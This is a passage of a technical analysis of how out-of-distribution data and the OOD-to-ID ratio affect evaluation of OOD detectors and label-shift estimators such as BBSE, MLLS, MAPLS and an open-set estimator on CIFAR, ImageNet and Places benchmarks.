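Holding out classes, however, makes the task smaller. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give the example of treating six classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the other four as OOD. They accept that this suits the study of hard OOD cases, but argue that having so few classes makes the benchmark less representative of real problems. Holding out classes also requires training a new classifier for each choice of held-out classes. With separate OOD datasets, the same network can be used for every ratio and every pool,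 so r can be changed while everything else stays fixed. In the main results of Garg and colleagues, the novel share changes along with the dataset, so a difference between CIFAR-10 and Tabula Muris could come from either.

Whether held-out classes or images from another dataset are more realistic depends on what the unknown images are. At the shelter, a hedgehog photographed in the same room with the same camera is like a held-out class, as is a new disease seen on the same hospital's scanner. A scanned vet bill uploaded by mistake is more like an image from another dataset. The hedgehog case is harder, and it is more relevant to label shift because a new class appears in an otherwise familiar stream of images.

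ImageNet is large enough to supply both the known classes and the OOD data. ImageNet-200 leaves out 800 ImageNet classes, whose validation images, at 50 per class, could provide 40,000 OOD images. A researcher could sub-sample these to any ratio in the grid and still have 200 known classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the training images of those 800 classes for detectors that learn from OOD examples, so a fair test would have to exclude such detectors.

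### Near and far OOD

The ratio sets only the amount of OOD data. The researcher must separately choose which datasets supply it. Benchmarks commonly sort OOD datasets into near OOD, which resembles the known classes, and far OOD, which plainly differs from them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use these groups:

| Known classes | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places |
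| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR, the OOD datasets were sorted into near and far groups by content. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, so pairing them removes many of the differences between datasets that a detector could use as shortcuts, without reducing the number of known classes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to divide clearly by content, so its OOD datasets were sorted by how well existing detectors did on them. The result that near OOD is harder could therefore have turned out false on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it follows largely from how the groups were defined.

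On CIFAR-100, some detectors do worse on far OOD data than on near OOD data. A simple detector that flags an image when the classifier's highest score is low had an AUROC of 80.3% on near OOD and 77.8% on far OOD. On ImageNet-200, it had 83.3% on near OOD and 90.1% on far OOD. A classifier can give a confident score to an image that looks nothing like its training data, so far OOD data isn't necessarily easier to detect.

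The near and far labels also don't specify the mix of datasets within each group. Ye and colleagues average scores over the OOD datasets in a group, so each dataset has equal weight. If they had merged the four far datasets for CIFAR before sub-sampling, about half of the images would have come from MNIST because of its size. A far OOD sample of 22 would then have contained about 11 handwritten digits, 6 scenes, 4 house numbers and 1 texture.

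## How does the OOD-to-ID ratio change the scores?

Some measures describe the OOD images alone or the ID images alone, and their expected values are the same at every ratio r. Others mix the two groups, so they change with r even if the detector stays the same.

Take a detector that catches 95% of OOD images and wrongly flags 20% of ID images. On 1,000 ID images it raises 200 false alarms, whatever r is. At r = 1 it also raises 950 correct alarms, so its precision, the share of flagged images that really are OOD, is 950/1,150 or 83%. At r = 0.1 there are only 95 correct alarms and the precision is 32%. At r = 0.01 it is 4.5%. In general,

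precision = 0.95r / (0.95r + 0.20)

The table adds other common measures for this detector. The two area measures are calculated on the assumption that the detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for ID and OOD images.

| Measure | r = 1 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images caught | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| ID images wrongly flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
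| Average of the two error rates | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Precision | 83% | 32% | 4.5% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, OOD positive | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy at telling ID from OOD | 87.5% | 81.4% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy of a program that flags nothing | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

At the two lower ratios, a program that flags no images as OOD has higher accuracy than the detector. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns about this problem. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) avoids it by averaging the two error rates with equal weight, as if ID and OOD images were equally common, and choosing the threshold with the lowest average.

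### Which precision-recall score?

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also depends on which group counts as positive, because random guessing scores the fraction of positives, as *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) points out. At r = 0.01, guessing scores 1% if OOD images are the positives and 99% if ID images are. An AUPR of 95% would therefore be excellent in the first case but worse than guessing in the second. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) cites papers that follow each convention.

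The ratios differ between papers too. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses one OOD image for every five ID images in all its experiments, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) uses equal numbers. The detector in the table would have an AUPR of 0.87 at the first paper's ratio and 0.96 at the second's.

This sensitivity is also the reason to report AUPR. AUROC stays at 0.96 even at r = 0.01, where more than 95 of every 100 alarms are false. But AUPR applies only to the ratio in the test set, which may be far from the ratio in use. If a paper gives the share of OOD images caught and the share of ID images wrongly flagged, readers can calculate the precision for any r.

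The false-positive rate at 95% recall doesn't depend on r, but it also has two definitions, which can give different numbers for the same detector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images and report the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets it to accept 95% of ID images and reports the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID.

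Measures that don't depend on the OOD-to-ID ratio r still get noisier when there are few OOD images. With 2,230 ID images, a standard approximation gives an AUROC of 0.90 a standard error of about 0.005 with 2,230 OOD images, 0.014 with 223 and 0.044 with 22. Published detectors often differ by less than 0.044.

With 22 OOD images, the false-positive rate at 95% recall also depends on a threshold set by a single image, because reaching at least 95% recall means catching 21 of the 22. In nine samples out of ten, such a threshold would catch between 80% and 98% of OOD images in general. The average is about 91%, below the 95% target. A threshold that catches fewer OOD images also flags fewer ID images, so the detector looks slightly better than it is.

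### How OOD images distort a K-class estimate

A closed-set estimator such as BBSE or MLLS has no class for OOD images, so it must count each one towards the known classes. Garg and colleagues say that traditional label-shift methods "break" when an unseen class appears. A short derivation gives the size of the error for BBSE.

Let M be the confusion matrix, whose column j gives the shares of class j's images that the classifier assigns to each class. Let q be the corresponding shares for OOD images. The average prediction over the mixed test set is

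u = (M·π + r·q) / (1 + r)

BBSE multiplies u by the inverse of M. The result is

π̂ = π/(1 + r) + a·r/(1 + r), where a = M⁻¹·q

The estimate is a weighted average of the true ID mix, π, and a, the mix of known classes that would produce the same distribution of predictions as the OOD images. The weight on a is r/(1 + r), the OOD share of the test set. If the classifier never confuses the known classes, a gives the proportion of OOD images it assigns to each class. Otherwise, the entries of a still add up to 1, but some can be negative.

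Suppose the shelter's ID photos are 10% cats, 60% dogs and 30% rabbits, and the classifier sorts them perfectly. The OOD photos show hedgehogs and tortoises, and the classifier calls 20% of them cats and 80% rabbits.

| Test set | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ID mix | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| Estimate at r = 1 | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0.465 |
| Estimate at r = 0.1 | 10.9% | 54.5% | 34.5% | 0.015 |
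| Estimate at r = 0.01 | 10.1% | 59.4% | 30.5% | 0.0002 |

At r = 1 the estimated share of dogs is half the true share, and the error is larger than the 0.38 error from doing nothing. Collecting more photos wouldn't help, because the average prediction would converge to the same wrong mix.

With a balanced source, the error from contamination alone is

(r/(1 + r))² · K · Σⱼ (aⱼ − πⱼ)²

The first factor is 1/4 at r = 1, 1/121 at r = 0.1 and about 1/10,000 at r = 0.01. Contamination therefore matters about 30 times less at r = 0.1 than at r = 1, and about 84 times less at r = 0.01 than at r = 0.1.

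The formula also implies that, ignoring sampling noise, correction beats doing nothing as long as the OOD share is below the square root of the ratio of the do-nothing error to K·Σ(aⱼ − πⱼ)². In the shelter this limit is √(0.38/1.86), or 45%. It is lower when the ID shift is milder or when the OOD images resemble only a few classes.

For MLLS, the formula is exact only if the classifier gives every image a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. With less certain scores, MLLS reweights the OOD images along with the ID ones. An OOD image whose score is split between dog and rabbit then counts more towards whichever class MLLS currently estimates to be more common, which can concentrate the contamination further.

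### Adding a class for everything else

One method estimates the share of each of the K known classes separately and treats the remainder as the OOD share. Garg and colleagues found that this grossly underestimates the OOD share because the bias accumulates over the K estimates. With a hundred known classes and r = 0.01, overestimating each class's share by 0.01 percentage points would reduce the estimated OOD share to about zero.

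The paper's own method, PULSE, first estimates the relative proportions of the known classes and resamples the source data to match. It then trains a network on the target images to estimate the OOD share, but this network must be retrained for each new target set.

The estimator Ye and colleagues proposed in 2025 reuses a trained classifier instead. It combines the classifier's K scores, fⱼ(x), with a detector's score, h(x), which represents the probability that an image is ID. Each known class gets a score of h(x)·fⱼ(x), and the OOD class gets 1 − h(x). These K + 1 scores sum to 1, so the score correction for ordinary label shift also works on them once the source has a prior over K + 1 classes.

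The labelled source has no OOD images, so its ID share has to come from the detector. The first stage uses the OOD reference images, which are ID images blended with noise. A setting γ controls the amount, so that γ = 0.1 means 90% image and 10% noise. Let μ₁ be the average of h over ID images and μ₀ its average over the reference set. If h is a true probability, its average over the whole source must equal the source's ID share, which gives

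source ID share = μ₀ / (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.3, the share is 0.75. If 75% of the images were ID and the rest were reference images, the detector's mean score would equal the ID share.

The second stage runs the MLLS expectation-maximisation algorithm on the combined scores, with K + 1 classes instead of K. Ye and colleagues prove that this converges to a maximum-likelihood estimate if their assumptions about the two classifiers hold. In their experiments, they also add the Dirichlet prior from MAPLS for the known classes and run the algorithm for 100 rounds.

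Suppose the shelter's classifier gives a hedgehog an 80% probability of being a rabbit and 10% each for cat and dog, and the detector's score is h = 0.4. With a source ID share of 0.75 and equal known classes, all four source shares are 0.25. If the current target estimate is half OOD, with the ID half split 10/60/30 as before, the hedgehog counts as 0.83 of an OOD image and only 0.13 of a rabbit. A closed-set method with the same ID mix would count it as 0.77 of a rabbit.

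The third stage corrects the estimated ID share, because real detector scores are rarely true probabilities:

corrected ID share = (estimated ID share − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀)

For example, if half the test images are ID, the average of h is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the formula turns 0.6 into 0.5. The formula is the two-class version of BBSE's correction. Ye and colleagues' justification holds only if the detector gives every known class the same average score or the ID classes haven't shifted. If μ₁ and μ₀ are close together, small errors in either become large errors in the result.

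The correction also relies on noisy ID images getting the same average score as real OOD images. If the real OOD images averaged 0.5 instead of 0.3, the uncorrected estimate of the ID share would be 0.7 and the corrected one 0.67, so the estimated OOD share would be a third instead of a half. In the published plots, the correction generally brings the estimated ID share closer to the truth. The estimates lie roughly on straight lines, as the formula implies, but each line is based on only three ratios.

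### CIFAR-100 at three ratios

Ye and colleagues compared the open-set estimator with closed-set methods at the three ratios from their test grid. The errors below are for a forward long-tailed test set with R = 10. The open-set estimator uses γ = 0.1 and OpenMax, a detector that models the features of each known class with a statistical distribution.

| Method | Near, r = 1 | Near, r = 0.1 | Near, r = 0.01 | Far, r = 1 | Far, r = 0.1 | Far, r = 0.01 |
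|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| BBSE | 0.560 | 0.121 | 0.107 | 4.128 | 0.253 | 0.109 |
| MLLS | 0.906 | 0.114 | 0.088 | 9.633 | 0.348 | 0.092 |
| MAPLS | 0.700 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 7.469 | 0.290 | 0.094 |
| Open-set estimator | 0.396 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 2.152 | 0.082 | 0.047 |

The errors cover only the known classes, so a method could score well here and still misjudge the OOD share.

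At r = 1 with far OOD data, every estimator that corrects for label shift does worse than making no correction. The open-set estimator's error is five times the uncorrected error, and MLLS's is more than twenty times. With four other detectors in the same setting, the open-set estimator's error fell to between 1.0 and 1.3, still more than double the uncorrected error. RLLS matches the uncorrected error because it again leaves its weights at almost exactly 1.

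At r = 0.01 the test is nearly closed-set, and each method has almost the same error on near and far data. The contamination formula fits this pattern well. If we take BBSE's error of 0.109 on far data at r = 0.01 as its error without contamination, about 4.02 of its error at r = 1 comes from OOD images. Dividing this by 30 gives a predicted contribution of 0.13 at r = 0.1, close to the 0.14 in the table. For near OOD data, the predicted contribution and the one in the table are both about 0.015.

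By the same calculation, BBSE would score the same as doing nothing at a ratio of about 0.7 on near OOD data and 0.16 on far OOD data. The grid has no ratios between 0.1 and 1, so it doesn't show where each method starts to do harm.

### Why far OOD data does more damage here

Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe CIFAR's far OOD images as easier to detect. The larger errors of closed-set methods don't contradict this, since these methods don't detect OOD images. Their errors depend on which classes they assign those images to.

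Judging by the BBSE errors, near OOD images affected the estimate as if they were spread evenly over about 42 of the hundred classes, and far OOD images as if over about six. Near OOD images plausibly resemble many known classes because they show many kinds of objects and animals, whereas a classifier may well assign most handwritten digits to the same few classes. This explanation is an inference from the error formula, not a finding reported by Ye and colleagues.

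A detector reduces the contamination error by removing OOD images before they are counted towards known classes. If the detector from the start of this section removed every image it flagged, 5% of the OOD images and 80% of the ID images would remain. At r = 1, the OOD weight would then fall from 50% to 5.9%. The contamination error would be about 70 times smaller, provided that the remaining OOD images were mistaken for the same classes as before and the false alarms were spread evenly across the known classes.

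OpenMax achieved much less than that on CIFAR-100. The fairest comparison is with MAPLS, because both methods use the same prior for the known classes. Adding the extra class and the detector cut the error at r = 1 by 43% on near OOD data and 71% on far OOD data.

At r = 0.01, the open-set estimator's error is about half that of MAPLS. Contamination can account for only about 0.003 of the difference of more than 0.04, so most of the lead must have another cause. Perhaps the detector makes images that confuse the classifier count less towards the known classes. The advantage depends on which detector is used, since a version based on nearest neighbours had an error of 0.14 at this ratio, worse than MAPLS.

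### How much noise goes into the reference set

Ye and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 0.5 and describe the performance as stable. This is fair at the two lower ratios, but at r = 1, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the error from 0.396 to 0.473 on near OOD data and from 2.152 to 3.100 on far OOD data. Above 0.2, the errors hardly changed.

With near OOD data and forward order, γ = 0.1 is the only one of the five values that beats doing nothing at r = 1. Its lead is small, and in backward order its error is 0.428, practically equal to the error from doing nothing. The default for CIFAR-100 is also 0.1, while CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 use 0.2. A user who doesn't know what OOD images to expect has no obvious way to choose γ.

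### Correction still helps on CIFAR-10

The results at r = 1 are much better with ten classes. These are the errors for the same forward test at R = 10, including a second version of the open-set estimator whose detector uses the classifier's largest logit (raw score).

| Method | Near, r = 1 | Near, r = 0.1 | Near, r = 0.01 | Far, r = 1 | Far, r = 0.1 | Far, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
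| Doing nothing | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| BBSE | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.400 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| MLLS | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.458 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Open-set, OpenMax | 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.186 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Open-set, largest logit | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every method in this table beats doing nothing, even at r = 1 with far OOD data, partly because of the number of classes. If all OOD images were classified as a single class, the contamination error at r = 1 would be about K/4, which is 2.5 for CIFAR-10 and 25 for CIFAR-100. The error from doing nothing at a given R hardly depends on K, so the contamination error can exceed it much more easily when there are many classes.

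In backward order, however, the closed-set methods do worse than doing nothing at r = 1. BBSE's far error rises to 0.568 and MLLS's to 0.644, while the do-nothing error stays the same. The classifier presumably mistakes OOD images more often for the classes at the front of CIFAR-10's list, which are the rare ones in a backward test. The open-set estimator still helps there, with an error of 0.225 using OpenMax and 0.035 using the largest logit.

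The size of the ID shift also matters. On CIFAR-100 in forward order, raising R from 10 to 100 at r = 1 increases BBSE's error on far OOD data only from 4.1 to 4.4, while the do-nothing error more than triples, to 1.405. At R = 100, the open-set estimator's error is therefore slightly below the do-nothing error with four of the five detectors. At α = 10, the do-nothing error is only 0.105, and at r = 1 the estimator's error is not below it with any of the detectors, on near or far OOD data.

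On ImageNet-200, far OOD data can be easier than near OOD data. In the forward test with R = 10 and r = 1, the largest-logit version had an error of 0.194 on near data and 0.118 on far, against 0.436 for doing nothing. MLLS had the usual larger error on far data, 4.095 against 1.152 on near. Far OOD images add more error when they are counted towards the known classes, but a detector that catches enough of them can more than offset this. OpenMax evidently didn't catch enough, since its errors were 0.699 on near data and 2.500 on far.

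### A different ratio, a different best detector

The ratio can also reverse a comparison of detectors. Top-1 accuracy in an open-set test is the share of images that end up in the right one of the K + 1 classes. If A is the accuracy on ID images and B is the share of OOD images assigned to the extra class, the overall accuracy is

(A + r·B) / (1 + r)

In Ye and colleagues' forward test on CIFAR-100 with R = 10 and near OOD data, the corrected classifier had these accuracies:

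| Detector | r = 1 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 62.95% | 65.25% | 65.70% |
| Largest logit | 71.25% | 57.70% | 54.47% |

The largest-logit detector leads OpenMax by 8 points at r = 1 and trails it by 11 at r = 0.01. Solving the formula for the first and last columns gives OpenMax about 66% on ID images and 60% on OOD images, compared with 54% and 88% for the largest logit. With these values, the formula gives 65.2% for OpenMax and 57.2% for the largest logit at r = 0.1, close to the published results. The largest-logit detector catches more OOD images but also rejects more ID images. The two detectors would tie at a ratio of about 0.4.

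A detector that rejects some known classes more than others can also distort the estimated mix of ID classes, even when almost no OOD images are present. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.01, in the forward test with R = 10, the open-set estimator with the Ash detector had an error of 0.211, about a hundred times that of MLLS, which ignores the OOD class.

Correction can also raise accuracy even when it increases the estimation error. With OpenMax and far OOD data at r = 1 on CIFAR-100, correcting the scores raised accuracy slightly, from 66.58% to 66.78%, although the error in the weights was about five times what it would have been without correction. One badly overestimated class could explain this. If a single weight is too high by 15 and the other 99 are exact, the mean squared error is 2.25, but the correction still improves the choice between any two of the other classes.

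## Do the rankings of methods hold from one simulated shift to another?

The rankings often change from one simulated shift to another. Ye and colleagues' comparison, run to test MAPLS, is large enough to show where the top-ranked method changes. It has 12 training sets: eight versions of CIFAR-100, from balanced to R = 200, and a standard and a long-tailed version each of ImageNet and Places. Each classifier was tested on 22 kinds of test set, for 264 combinations in all. Of the 22, 11 were balanced or had classes in forward or backward order, five had classes in shuffled order, and six came from Dirichlet draws.

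Every method has a hard and a soft version. For BBSE and RLLS, the hard version uses the classifier's predicted classes and the soft version uses its full scores. For MLLS and MAPLS, the hard version estimates the source prior by counting labels, and the soft version estimates it by averaging the classifier's scores.

### Forward and backward order have different winners

Here are the accuracies for ImageNet-LT, the long-tailed training set.

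| Method | Forward, R = 25 | Balanced | Backward, R = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.6% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| BBSE, soft | 61.0% | 48.2% | 37.9% |
| MAPLS, hard | 60.7% | 50.3% | 41.3% |
| MAPLS, soft | 60.3% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| MLLS, hard | 59.1% | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| MLLS, soft | 58.5% | 46.3% | 39.3% |

The uncorrected classifier ranks first in the forward test and last in the other two. Correcting it with soft MAPLS lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in forward order and raises it by 15.9 in backward order. With only these two orders, the uncorrected classifier would have higher average accuracy than soft MAPLS if more than 88% of cases were forward.

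In the forward test there is hardly anything to correct. The error is 0.11 without correction and 14 with soft MAPLS. Part of the latter comes from the method's pull towards equal class proportions. The smallest class has 5 of about 115,800 training images, so an equal share of the test set would give it a weight of 23. If the pull makes up a tenth of the estimate, it adds 2.3 to the class's estimated weight. Accuracy falls much less than one would expect from the error, probably because inflating a rare class's weight changes a prediction only if the classifier already gave that class a noticeable score. In the backward test, soft MAPLS reduces the error from 185 without correction to 55.

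The drop in forward order was 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 with a training ratio of 100, but only 0.1 points on Places-LT. With balanced training on CIFAR-100, soft MAPLS gained 2 to 3 points in both orders.

### Why a long-tailed training set can ruin BBSE

BBSE is competitive on CIFAR-100 when the training data is balanced. Its soft version had the lowest error of any method, 0.014, on the forward test at R = 2. But once the training ratio reached 50, the hard version's average error was above half a million in eight of the 11 ordered tests.

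BBSE inverts the confusion matrix, which only works well if each class produces a distinctive pattern of predictions. Suppose a shelter's program has seen very few rabbits. It labels 90% of cats as cats, but also labels 88% of rabbits as cats. If the test set has only these two animals, the share of photos labelled "cat" is

0.88 + 0.02 × (true share of cats)

To recover the true share of cats, BBSE subtracts 0.88 and divides by 0.02, which multiplies the sampling error by 50. With 400 photos, half of them cats, the share labelled "cat" has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the estimated share of cats has a standard error of 78 points. If rabbits made up 1% of the training data, converting shares to weights would multiply the rabbit error by another 100, and the mean squared error of the weights would be about 3,000. If the rates at which cats and rabbits are labelled "cat" differed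 by 0.02 points instead of 2, the mean squared error would be about 30 million.

A matrix like this is nearly singular, meaning that very different class proportions lead to almost the same predictions. If the classifier never predicts some class, the matrix has a row of zeros and no inverse. On CIFAR-100 with a training ratio of 50, the smallest class has only ten training images, so the classifier may well predict it rarely.

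BBSE's largest errors, which are in the millions, are possible only if it estimated some class shares far below 0% or above 100%. The smallest class makes up 10 of 12,600 training images, so its weight can't exceed 1,260 if the shares are valid. Even an estimate that put the whole test set in that class would have an error of only about 16,000. Forcing the estimate to be a valid prior would remove the most extreme errors, but it wouldn't make BBSE accurate.

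Using the classifier's full scores (soft BBSE) rather than only its top prediction (hard BBSE) helps a lot, because a class that is never the top prediction can still receive part of the score. On the ordered ImageNet-LT tests, soft BBSE had errors from 1.7 to 153, while hard BBSE's errors were never below 70,000.

Changing the training prior also reverses the ranking of soft MLLS and soft BBSE. At α = 1 with 12,500 test images, soft MLLS had the lower error on standard ImageNet, 0.115 against 0.137 for soft BBSE. On ImageNet-LT, soft MLLS had an error of 83, compared with 28 for soft BBSE. MLLS relies on calibrated scores, and a network trained on five images of a class is unlikely to produce well-calibrated scores for that class.

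Balanced training doesn't guarantee that BBSE will work. On standard Places, which has 365 kinds of scene, hard BBSE had an error of about 1.4 on the balanced test, compared with 0.005 for doing nothing. Many of the scenes probably look too much alike for the classifier to separate.

### RLLS as a baseline

In the MAPLS tests, RLLS left its weights at nearly 1 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet and ImageNet-LT, its published accuracy is identical to that of the uncorrected classifier in every setting.

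The regularisation, which pulls the weights towards 1, is an obvious possible cause of RLLS's poor results, but its parameter value can't be the whole explanation. These tests used 0.01, following the original implementation, and Zhang and colleagues used the same value on CIFAR-10, where RLLS worked. With an uncalibrated classifier, 2,500 validation images and α = 1, its error there was 0.0026, compared with about 0.82 for no correction. CIFAR-100's larger number of classes may matter, or the way the code scales the penalty, or the solver that minimises it. The published settings don't show which. Rerunning one CIFAR-100 test with no penalty would at least show whether the penalty is involved.

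In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, RLLS accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a training ratio of 5 stayed between 63.1% and 63.5% as the test α rose from 1 to 3, while MLLS accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.3%. The accuracy of an uncorrected classifier would also stay level, because its expected value is the same for every symmetric Dirichlet setting.

Beating RLLS on these datasets therefore shows only that a method is better than no correction, which is a much weaker claim than beating a well-tuned regularised estimator. Reporting the uncorrected accuracy next to every method would reveal this problem. A method that matches the uncorrected accuracy across the whole table needs fixing before it can be used as a baseline.

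### What a share of wins depends on

Ye and colleagues summarise their results by the share of settings in which MAPLS has the lowest estimation error. For shuffled tests it is 50% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on both ImageNet and Places. For Dirichlet tests it is 52%, 75% and 92% in the same order. For ordered tests it is 55%, 82% and 68%, and counting the wins by direction gives a very different picture:

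| Dataset | Forward | Balanced | Backward | All ordered tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 40 | 7 of 8 | 31 of 40 | 55% |
| ImageNet | 7 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 82% |
| Places | 4 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 68% |

MAPLS won 35% of the forward tests and 85% of the backward ones. RLLS, which in practice means no correction, won 24 of the 39 forward tests that MAPLS lost. MAPLS's overall share of wins would fall if the grid had more forward tests.

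The ranking also depends on the training set. On CIFAR-100, MAPLS won 2 of the 11 ordered tests with balanced training and 8 of 11 with a training ratio of 50. Seven of the eight CIFAR-100 training sets are long-tailed, so most of the grid covers cases in which MAPLS does better.

The published percentages match a count in which MAPLS wins whenever either of its versions does, but a user has to pick one version in advance. On the ordered ImageNet tests, the soft version alone beats every older method in 73% of settings and the hard version alone does so in 55%, compared with the published 82%.

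The same problem affects comparisons between older methods. These are the errors of soft MLLS and soft BBSE on CIFAR-100 with balanced training, where F is forward, B is backward and the number is R:

| Method | F50 | F25 | F10 | F5 | F2 | Balanced | B2 | B5 | B10 | B25 | B50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLS | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
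| BBSE | 0.098 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.077 | 0.102 |

MLLS wins 7 of the 11 tests. BBSE wins 4 of the 5 with R up to 5, and MLLS wins all 6 with R of 10 or more. MLLS leads overall only because the grid contains more tests of severe shift than of mild shift.

A win share also doesn't measure the size of the lead. On the backward Places test at R = 50, MAPLS beat MLLS with an error of 0.1836 against 0.1845. That win counts as much as the one on the balanced ImageNet-LT test, where MAPLS had an error of 1.7 and the best older method had 10.6.

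MAPLS had the highest accuracy in 13 of the 22 ordered ImageNet tests (59%), and the uncorrected classifier had the highest in the other nine. Among the corrections other than RLLS, MAPLS was the most accurate in 20 of the 22 tests. Soft BBSE beat it in the other two, the forward ImageNet-LT tests at R = 25 and R = 50.

### Does a Dirichlet prior help on Dirichlet tests?

Any help that MAPLS gets from its Dirichlet prior on Dirichlet tests should depend on the α of the test. The weight that MAPLS puts on the data is

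λ = N / (N + K(α₀ − 1))

where N is the number of test images and α₀ is the concentration parameter that MAPLS assumes. If the test priors come from draws at α = 1, the matching assumption is α₀ = 1. Then λ is 1 and MAPLS turns into MLLS, so any pull towards equal classes is a mismatch. At α = 10, with 100 classes and 2,500 images, the matching λ is 0.74. If the classifier's scores are accurate, MAPLS should therefore beat MLLS at α = 10 but not at α = 1.

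With balanced training, the soft versions do this on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The last column divides the error of MAPLS by that of MLLS, so a value below 1 means MAPLS has the lower error.

| Test | MLLS | MAPLS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet, α = 10, 7,500 images | 0.0244 | 0.0188 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, shuffled, R = 2 | 0.0256 | 0.0168 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, shuffled, R = 5 | 0.0293 | 0.0258 | 0.88 |
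| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet, α = 1, 2,500 images | 0.0436 | 0.0612 | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-100, shuffled, R = 50 | 0.0445 | 0.0675 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, Dirichlet, α = 1, 12,500 images | 0.1154 | 0.1160 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet, shuffled, R = 50 | 0.1121 | 0.1144 | 1.02 |

The shuffled tests are a useful comparison because their class sizes don't come from a Dirichlet distribution. A shuffled test at R = 50 is about as severe as a draw at α = 1, and the two ratios are close. A draw at α = 10 falls between R = 2 and R = 5 in both severity and ratio. How MAPLS compares with MLLS therefore seems to depend mostly on the severity of the shift, though MAPLS may benefit slightly more on Dirichlet draws. On Places the ratio was 0.97 at α = 1 with 7,500 images and 1.09 in the shuffled test at R = 50, but those test sets may differ in size.

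Averaged over many symmetric Dirichlet draws or many shuffles, every class has the same share. A method that pulls its estimate towards equal class shares therefore pulls it towards the correct average in both families, and towards the exact answer on a balanced test. One experiment on ImageNet-LT ran MAPLS with fixed values of λ, where a lower λ means less use of the test images. On the balanced test, the error fell with each decrease in λ, from 84 at λ = 1 to 1.8 at λ = 0.1. The best of these values was 0.9 on the forward test at R = 50 and 0.7 on the backward test.

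This suggests adding a baseline that always estimates all classes to be equally common. Its expected error on Dirichlet tests is the do-nothing error minus the do-nothing error on a balanced test. On ImageNet-LT at α = 10, that difference is between 2 and 3, based on the RLLS results. The best published error there is 3.7, from hard MAPLS with 37,500 images, so the baseline would have beaten every method without using the images. At α = 1, the baseline's error would be about 27, while MAPLS has a lower error of 19 to 21. Some of the wins on long-tailed training sets may therefore be due more to a good default than to accurate estimation from the test images.

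The squared error of the weights exaggerates this effect because it depends heavily on classes that are rare in training. Those classes affect KL divergence less. In the ImageNet-LT tests of *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, guessing that all classes are equally common would give a KL divergence of about 0.42 at α = 1 and 0.19 at α = 2.5. MAPLS scored 0.227 and 0.164, so it beat the guess both times, but only narrowly at α = 2.5. BBSE scored 0.335 and 0.267, which is worse than the guess at α = 2.5, the milder shift.

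The paper claims reductions in divergence of up to 40% for FMAPLS and up to 12% for an online version that updates its estimate after each image. The 40% comes from Dirichlet tests on CIFAR-100 with the most uneven training sets. The reductions relative to MAPLS were:

| Training set | Shuffled test, R = 50 | Dirichlet test, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, training ratio 5 or 10 | 23% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, training ratio 20 or 50 | 33% | 40% |
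| ImageNet-LT | 21% | 24% |

The gain is larger on Dirichlet tests in every row, by 3 to 10 points, as we would expect if the assumed prior gave FMAPLS some advantage. But most of the gain remains on the shuffled tests, and without error bars it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

There is also reason to doubt that FMAPLS fits the test distribution closely. It sets each αⱼ in proportion to its current estimate of πⱼ, so its prior changes with the estimate and has no fixed shape to match. The estimate starts at equal class proportions, and a large scaling constant makes each step smaller. A run that stops early would therefore stay nearer to equal proportions, which again suits both kinds of test.

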